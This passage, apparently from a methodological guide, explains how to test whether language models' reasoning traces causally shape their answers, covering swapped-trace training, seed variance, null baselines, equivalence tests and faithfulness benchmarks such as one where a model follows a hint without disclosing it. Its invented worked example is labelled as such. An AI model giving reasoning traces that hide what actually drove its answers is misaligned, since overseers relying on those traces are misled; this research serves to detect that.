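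Training Qwen3-8B on swapped traces helped no more than training it on answers alone. Valmeekam and colleagues describe its results as largely consistent with the others and point to its improvement over the untrained model, which solved 1.3% of the branching mazes. But training on answers alone produced the same improvement, so the gain mostly reflects learning the task or its answer format. On the corridor mazes, only correct traces raised accuracy much above the answer-only level.

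Partly broken traces can still help. In the arithmetic study, the researchers shuffled all the tokens in the first 30% of each training trace's sentences and left the rest intact. The resulting model solved 75% of the 15-operation problems, compared with 25% without traces, yet none of its traces passed the checker. The checker rejects a trace with a scrambled opening even if every later step is sound, so zero validity doesn't mean the traces contain no useful calculation. *Shape of Thought* (2025) similarly reports that training on traces that all end in wrong answers can improve reasoning, partly because many of them still contain valid steps.

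### Why these results don't settle how an ordinary model uses its trace

When a model is trained on swapped traces, the trace contains no information about the answer to the question it is paired with, so the best strategy is to ignore the trace's content. Using the steps can help a model trained on correct traces, because those steps lead to the answer. If a model trained on swapped traces succeeds, the task can be learned without meaningful traces, but a model trained in the ordinary way may have learned to solve it differently.

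A correct answer after an invalid trace also doesn't show that the model got the answer elsewhere. On problems with 23 operations, the arithmetic model trained on correct traces gave 750 correct answers with invalid traces. In 377 of these cases, the trace was readable and its arithmetic was right, but a step used the wrong quantity. In 234 of the 377, the substituted quantity or the step's result happened to have the right value, and in 119 a later multiplication by zero removed the error. A model that followed its own trace line by line would have reached the correct answer in these 353 cases. The researchers state that they didn't measure causal faithfulness.

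A researcher could train one model on correct traces and another on swapped traces, then give both the same traces containing a planted mistake and compare their answers. If only the model trained on correct traces gave the answer the mistake implies, that would be evidence that ordinary training had taught it to use its steps.

### Variation between training runs

Training also depends on a random seed, a number that determines choices such as the starting parameters and the order of the examples. Two models trained on the same data with different seeds can perform quite differently. In experiments that compare training methods, this variation is the equivalent of the rerun baseline.

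Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, measured how much scores varied between training runs while training models to reason in Greek. They trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or method they had been trying to interpret. The models always chose the most likely next token and answered the same questions, so the differences came from training.

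More test questions can't reduce this noise, because the unit of analysis is now the trained model. If runs have a standard deviation of σ, detecting a difference of Δ at the 5% level with 90% power takes about

n = 2 × [(1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ]²

runs per condition. With their σ of 4.4 points, a difference of 6.3 points needs 11 runs per condition and a difference of 3.2 points needs 40.

Seed variation affects some conclusions about broken traces more than others. Two arithmetic models trained on correct traces scored 58.0% and 47.3% on the 23-operation problems. This 10.7-point gap is large, but much smaller than the 67-point gap between correct and swapped traces at 20 operations. In the maze study, swapped traces beat correct ones on cave-like mazes by 33 points with one seed and 22 with another, so the advantage is unlikely to be noise. The 3.4-point advantage on branching mazes comes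 from one run with each kind of trace and is weak evidence that swapped traces are better.

Variation between seeds also depends on the training data, so researchers should measure it in every condition. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) trained Llama-2 on data with 40% of the labels flipped. With one seed the model lost no accuracy, with another it lost 11%, and with a third it collapsed. Safety measures can also vary by seed. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a one-billion-parameter Llama model had a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another after otherwise identical training.

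A permutation test can't produce a small p-value from too few runs. With one model per condition, there are only two ways to assign the labels, so p can't fall below 1/2. With three per condition there are 20 ways, so the one-sided p-value is 0.05 even if every model trained on correct traces beats every model in the other condition. With four per condition there are 70 ways, as in Fisher's experiment with eight cups of tea. To support a claim about swapped traces in general, a researcher should also draw a new random swap for each run, because any single assignment of traces to questions may be atypical.

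## Choosing and combining null baselines

The table compares the main baselines. A rejection means results with the intact trace, or the real edit, differ clearly from results with the baseline.

| Baseline | What it preserves | What it destroys | What a rejection shows | What stays confounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun of the intact trace | The whole trace | Nothing | The edit changed more than sampling does | Everything the edit altered |
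| No trace | The question | The whole trace | The model uses the trace in some way | Length, copying, vocabulary and meaning |
| Filler of the same length | Length | All the trace's text | The text matters as well as its length | Harm done by the filler, copying |
| Trace from a similar question | Topic, fluency, form of argument | The match between trace and question | This trace supplies something the other lacks | Copying of the stated answer |
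| Answer removed | The steps and their order | Every statement of the answer | The model uses the written answer | Effects of the gap |
| Words shuffled | Word counts | Phrases and sentences | The arrangement of the words matters | Trouble reading scrambled text |
| Sentences shuffled, last one fixed | Every statement and the ending | The order of the steps | Step order matters | Broken references such as "this" |
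| Random deletion of the same size | The amount removed | The choice of step | The chosen step matters more than most | Position and type of step |
| Placebo edit | Meaning, and the edit's size and place | The exact wording | The planted mistake's content matters | Copying of the mistake, imperfect matching |
| Forgetting an irrelevant step | The amount of retraining | The link to the real step | The real step's topic or claim supports the answer | Vocabulary, unequal damage to the model |
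| Retraining with a new seed | Data and method | The original random choices | Two kinds of training differ by more than chance | Every other difference between them |

Each baseline leaves at least one other explanation open, so a researcher has to combine several to show that answers depend on the content of the reasoning steps.

### Matching baselines to rival explanations

The first step is to state the claim precisely, including the model, the type of question and the stage being tested, such as the readout. Testing whether the trace raises accuracy requires only a comparison with no trace, but testing whether the answers depend on what the steps assert requires several baselines.

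The researcher then lists the other explanations for the expected result and chooses a baseline for each. A good baseline keeps the feature behind the rival explanation but destroys the meaning. For example, if the vocabulary alone might explain the benefit, shuffling the words keeps the vocabulary but breaks up the statements. A correct answer line can hide the effect of the steps, so it is usually better to remove the answer from every condition. Wang and Wei similarly chose a separate control for each rival explanation.

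Finally, the researcher chooses the statistic, the scoring program and the smallest difference that would matter before seeing any results. The scoring method alone can change a conclusion. Pan and Pan cite a 2026 study in which a pattern-matching program gave a score of 74.4% and an AI judge gave 69.7% on the same data, and switching between them reversed the ranking of models.

### Why the largest p-value decides

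A claim that answers depend on the meaning of the steps fails if any one rival explanation can account for the result. The trace must therefore beat every relevant baseline, so the test uses the largest of the p-values. Statisticians call this an intersection–union test. Winkler, Webster and colleagues (2016), in *Non-parametric combination and related permutation tests for neuroimaging*, contrast it with the union–intersection test, which uses the smallest p-value to test for an effect in at least one comparison.

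More comparisons make false positives more likely in a union–intersection test. With five independent comparisons and no real effects, at least one p-value falls below 0.05 in 23% of studies. Trying five baselines and reporting only the most favourable one also raises the false-positive rate.

An intersection–union test needs no such correction. If the claim is false because vocabulary explains everything, the comparison that controls for vocabulary rejects its null hypothesis at most 5% of the time. All the comparisons together can't reject more often than that one, so the false-positive rate for the whole claim is also at most 5%.

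The disadvantage is low power. If three independent comparisons each have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, all three will detect it only 51% of the time. Winkler and colleagues also note that the test becomes more conservative when several of the null hypotheses are true. With three independent comparisons and no real effects, all three reject the null only about once in 8,000 studies. *Improving the power for detecting overlapping genes* offers a less conservative version for finding genes that stand out in several experiments.

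This rule applies only to baselines that the claim has to beat. Adding an irrelevant baseline can make a true claim fail, which is another reason to choose the baselines in advance.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A researcher has 400 arithmetic questions with stored traces, and a model answers each question once under each of six conditions. The answers are free-form numbers, so lucky guesses are rare.

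| Condition | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Intact trace | 328 | 82.0% |
| Rerun of the intact trace | 326 | 81.5% |
| No trace | 168 | 42.0% |
| Answer removed | 292 | 73.0% |
| Answer removed, words shuffled | 256 | 64.0% |
| Placebo edit | 276 | 69.0% |

The placebo edit also starts from the trace with the answer removed. Another model then rewords every remaining sentence without changing its meaning. Like the shuffle, this alters the text from beginning to end.

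The researcher's claim is that the model uses the way the words in the steps fit together, in addition to the written answer and the vocabulary. The paired comparisons are:

| Comparison | Right only in the first | Right only in the second | Difference (points) | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact and rerun | 15 | 13 | 0.5 | −2.1 to 3.1 | 0.71 |
| Intact and no trace | 172 | 12 | 40 | 34.6 to 45.4 | <0.0001 |
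| Intact and answer removed | 50 | 14 | 9 | 5.2 to 12.8 | <0.0001 |
| Answer removed and no trace | 142 | 18 | 31 | 25.6 to 36.4 | <0.0001 |
| Answer removed and shuffled | 62 | 26 | 9 | 4.5 to 13.5 | 0.0001 |
| Answer removed and placebo | 34 | 18 | 4 | 0.5 to 7.5 | 0.027 |
| Placebo and shuffled | 48 | 28 | 5 | 0.8 to 9.2 | 0.022 |
| Shuffled and no trace | 112 | 24 | 22 | 16.7 to 27.3 | <0.0001 |

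If b questions are right only in the first condition and c only in the second, the difference is (b − c)/n and its standard error is

√[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n.

For the placebo and the shuffle, this is √(76 − 1)/400, or 2.2 points. The p-values come from McNemar's test. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) describes the exact version as overly conservative, so the table uses the paper's mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split.

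Used alone, each baseline could have led to a different published conclusion:

| Only baseline | Result | Likely conclusion | What it overlooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Removing the answer and shuffling the words costs 18 points, a rerun 0.5 | The answers depend on the reasoning | The edit also removed the written answer |
| No trace | The trace adds 40 points | Reasoning drives the answers | Copying and vocabulary |
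| Answer removed | Accuracy falls by 9 points | The model copies its conclusion | The remaining steps still add 31 points |
| Answer removed, words shuffled | 22 of the 40 points survive | The trace is just a bag of useful words | Intact sentences add a further 9 points |
| Placebo edit | Rewording costs 4 points | The exact wording carries hidden information | Rewording may have introduced errors |

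The researcher's claim depends on three of the comparisons. The trace with the answer removed must beat no trace, because otherwise the model might be solving the questions unaided or copying. It must also beat the shuffled version, which has exactly the same vocabulary. The placebo must beat the shuffled version too, because otherwise any thorough alteration of the text might do as much harm. The three p-values are below 0.0001, 0.0001 and 0.022, so the claim passes at the 5% level because even the largest is under 0.05.

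The placebo comparison is the weakest part of the evidence. If the placebo had scored 66% instead of 69%, with splits of 42 and 34, its p-value would have been 0.36. The claim would have failed regardless of the other two p-values.

In these results, the trace helps a great deal even without its written answer. Much of that help remains when the words are scrambled, and keeping them in sentences adds 5 to 9 points. That gain may arise only because the model processes scrambled text poorly, and the placebo doesn't control for this because its sentences are fluent. Planting a mistake in the trace and counting the answers that follow it would better test whether the model uses what the sentences assert.

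### Showing that something makes no difference

Suppose the same researcher had used only 100 questions and found the same proportions. The placebo would have beaten the shuffle on 12 questions and lost on 7, which gives p = 0.26. The researcher could easily report that word order made no difference, even though the estimated difference would still be 5 points.

Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, explain that a non-significant result shows only a lack of strong evidence for a difference. To support a claim of no meaningful difference, they recommend an equivalence test. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and then runs two one-sided tests. The null hypothesis of one is that the true difference is above the upper margin, and that of the other is that it is below the lower margin. If both are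 rejected at the 5% level, the researcher can conclude that the conditions are equivalent for practical purposes. Because this is another intersection–union test, its overall p-value is the larger of the two.

An equivalent method is to check whether the 90% confidence interval lies within the margins. With 100 questions, the interval for the difference between the placebo and the shuffle runs from −2.1 to 12.1 points. It extends past a margin of 5 points, so the result is inconclusive. If there were no true difference and the two conditions disagreed on 19% of questions, as they do here, the researcher would need about 650 questions for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within 5 points. A margin of 3 points would require about 1,800 questions.

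The rerun in the full example passes because its interval, −1.7 to 2.7 points, lies within a margin of 3 points. This is evidence that the two runs of the experiment were comparable.

An equivalence test can also show that a statistically significant difference is too small to matter. If the placebo and the shuffle differed by 1 point on 10,000 questions, with the same 19% of disagreements, the p-value would again be 0.022. But the interval would be 0.3 to 1.7 points, well within a margin of 3.

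Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends setting the margin in advance, based on the smallest effect of interest. The right margin depends on the claim. Tomek and colleagues give the example of a drug that halves a muscle's force. If a fall of about 0.3 pH units would explain the weakness, a researcher could set a margin of 0.1 and rule out acidity as a sufficient explanation. Similarly, a researcher who wants to show only that word arrangement isn't the main source of the trace's 40-point benefit could reasonably set a margin of 10 points. The 400-question result meets that margin, because the interval for the difference between the placebo and the shuffle is 1.4 to 8.6 points. The interval also excludes zero, so word arrangement does have some effect.

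Since equal accuracy can hide changes to individual answers, a claim of no dependence should also compare the flip rate with the rerun baseline.

### How the order of removal affects the credit

The successive drops in the example don't necessarily show how much each feature of the trace contributed to the 40-point benefit. Removing the answer eliminated 9 points, shuffling the words eliminated another 9, and removing the words altogether eliminated the last 22. Dividing the benefit this way would attribute less than a quarter of it to the written answer.

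These shares hold only for that order of removal. If the researcher had shuffled the words first, the model might still have found the answer among them, and the shuffle might have had little effect. Removing the answer afterwards could have had a much larger effect. The six conditions don't test this, because none of them keeps the answer while breaking up the steps.

In Garcia's experiment that varied the steps and the answer line independently, Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy was 98 points lower with both wrong than with both right. The steps account for 38 of those points (39%) if the researcher corrupts the answer line first, but only 5 (5%) if the researcher corrupts the steps first.

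Averaging over the two orders gives the answer line 76.5 points and the steps 21.5. This average, the Shapley value, divides the total fairly but doesn't show that either feature can partly substitute for the other. Reporting accuracy for all four combinations is more informative.

### When the baseline is itself uncertain

Subtracting a baseline removes a bias but adds the baseline's own error. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) found that this error can be larger than the noise a permutation test measures.

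Braun looked for signs that benchmark questions had leaked into a model's training data by training a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to distinguish the benchmark questions from unseen ones. The two sets might also differ in style, so Braun estimated the effect of style by splitting the unseen questions into two groups, and subtracted this placebo baseline. The permutation test treated the baseline as exactly known.

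Braun re-estimated the baseline with eight random seeds in each of four audits of deliberately contaminated models. The baseline's standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the permutation null. When Braun added this variation to the null distribution, the p-value of the only significant result rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

The way independent errors combine explains the size of this change. If two independent sources of error have standard deviations s and rs, their combined standard deviation is s√(1 + r²). For this audit r was 1.31, so the total uncertainty was 1.65 times the uncertainty used to calculate the first p-value. There were other reasons to doubt the result. It came from a model that had seen the questions 7 times, while a model that had seen them 50 times showed no significant effect. The result also wasn't significant without the subtraction.

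The same problem can affect trace tests. In the worked example, the paired standard error includes variation between questions. If the researcher shuffles each trace independently, it also includes random variation between shuffles. But it doesn't include variation between placebo prompts, because one prompt produced all the placebo edits. A different prompt might have made them more or less harmful across the whole set.

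Suppose the researcher tries eight rewriting prompts and finds that placebo accuracy varies between them with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, beyond what sampling would cause. The standard error of the 5-point difference between placebo and shuffle rises from 2.2 to 2.6 points, and p rises from 0.02 to 0.06, so the claim no longer passes. Averaging the placebo over all eight prompts would reduce the error from prompt choice to about 0.5 points. If the average difference remained 5 points, p would fall back to about 0.025.

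### Checking a test on known cases

A carefully controlled test can still measure the wrong thing, so it helps to try the test on traces already labelled as faithful or unfaithful. *FaithCoT-Bench* provides more than 1,000 such traces from four models, labelled by two experts. It scores each detection method out of 100 using F1, which combines the share of flagged traces that are unfaithful with the share of unfaithful traces that the method flags.

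Planted mistakes beat a random classifier in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, with an average F1 of 44.9 compared with 32.2. But random guessing is a weak baseline. In the benchmark, 389 of 1,183 traces were labeled unfaithful, so flagging every trace would score an F1 of 49.5 on the pooled data. Flagging only traces with wrong answers would score 52.2, because they were labeled unfaithful more than twice as often as traces with correct answers. The pooled scores aren't directly comparable with an average over 16 combinations, but they suggest that planted mistakes may detect little that these simple rules would miss.

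The labels are also an imperfect standard of truth, because the experts could not observe the models' internal reasoning and looked for visible signs such as skipped steps. An AI judge that reads the whole trace averaged 62.3, but it looks for similar signs, so its higher score is weak evidence that it detects causal dependence. The data also need checking, because Angdembay and colleagues found that the documentation and the released data disagreed about the meaning of the four label codes. They worked out the correct meanings partly by reproducing each model's published accuracy.

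Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, control a model's reasons for its answer instead of judging what they are. They give one version of a model the false information that the singer Rihanna is a researcher, and another version that she is a lawyer. Both should answer that Rihanna isn't a singer, but for different reasons. An explanation that mentions research is faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second. A good faithfulness test should give the faithful explanation the higher score. The test's causal diagnosticity is the share of pairs in which it does so, and guessing would give 0.50.

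They applied this check to Lanham and colleagues' four tests, using two models and four tasks. The last column shows what happened when each test gave only a yes-or-no result.

| Test | Lowest of eight scores | Highest of eight scores | Qwen on fact-checking | Same, yes-or-no version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.286 | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.030 |
| Filler | 0.266 | 0.824 | 0.824 | 0.008 |
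| Planted mistakes | 0.405 | 0.599 | 0.493 | 0.074 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.509 | 0.609 | 0.561 | 0.278 |

Paraphrasing was the most consistent test, but it was significantly better than chance in only five of the eight cases. The filler test's results depended heavily on the model. On fact-checking, it ranked the faithful explanation higher in 82% of pairs for Qwen but only 28% for Gemma. None of the tests was significantly better than chance on questions that required several facts.

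The yes-or-no scores are very low partly because of ties. A yes-or-no test often gives both explanations the same result, and Zaman and Srivastava count only strict wins, so 0.50 isn't the right chance level for that column. The scores still show that these versions rarely separate the two explanations.

These known cases are also less certain than they look. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether each edited model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the other one. This was nearly always true on fact-checking but less than half the time on analogies, so the analogy edits may not have changed the model's reasons. The main experiments also used explanations written to fit the edits instead of the models' own traces, and no test had a matched control. Zaman and Srivastava suggest correcting the scores with edits that preserve the prediction, which would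 be close to subtracting a placebo.

Known cases can also come from the model's behaviour. According to Pan and Pan, Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called *Bona Fide* from questions that a model answers correctly outright and responses in which it follows a wrong hint. In the second group, the hint is known to have influenced the answer, so a researcher can check whether a test detects when the trace omits the hint. This check covers disclosure as well as causal dependence.

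A mathematical proof can show that a trace is necessary. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) uses tasks with a proven limit on how well a model can do without its trace. In one task, the model combines a sequence of elements from A₅, a group of 60 permutations. If a model exceeds the limit when it has its trace, the trace must be helping, and a sound test should detect this. The paper also uses two other groups of the same size as controls, for which the proven limit is 100%. Replacing the trace with filler reduced every model's performance to the baseline on all three groups. This drop shows that the models relied on their traces, but it can't show that the task required one.

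A researcher also needs cases in which the trace has no effect. The same paper found three trained versions of Qwen3 that ignored the trace when they had to answer immediately, so none of the alterations changed their accuracy. If a test indicated that those versions depended on the trace's meaning, the test would be faulty.

A simpler check works with any model. Braun recommends running the whole procedure on two random halves of the unseen questions, where there is no real difference to find, and repeating this 20 times. For traces, a researcher can replace the answers to the altered traces with answers from a second rerun and repeat the analysis many times. If more than about 5% of the p-values are below 0.05, something in the sampling, scoring or selection of questions is producing false positives.
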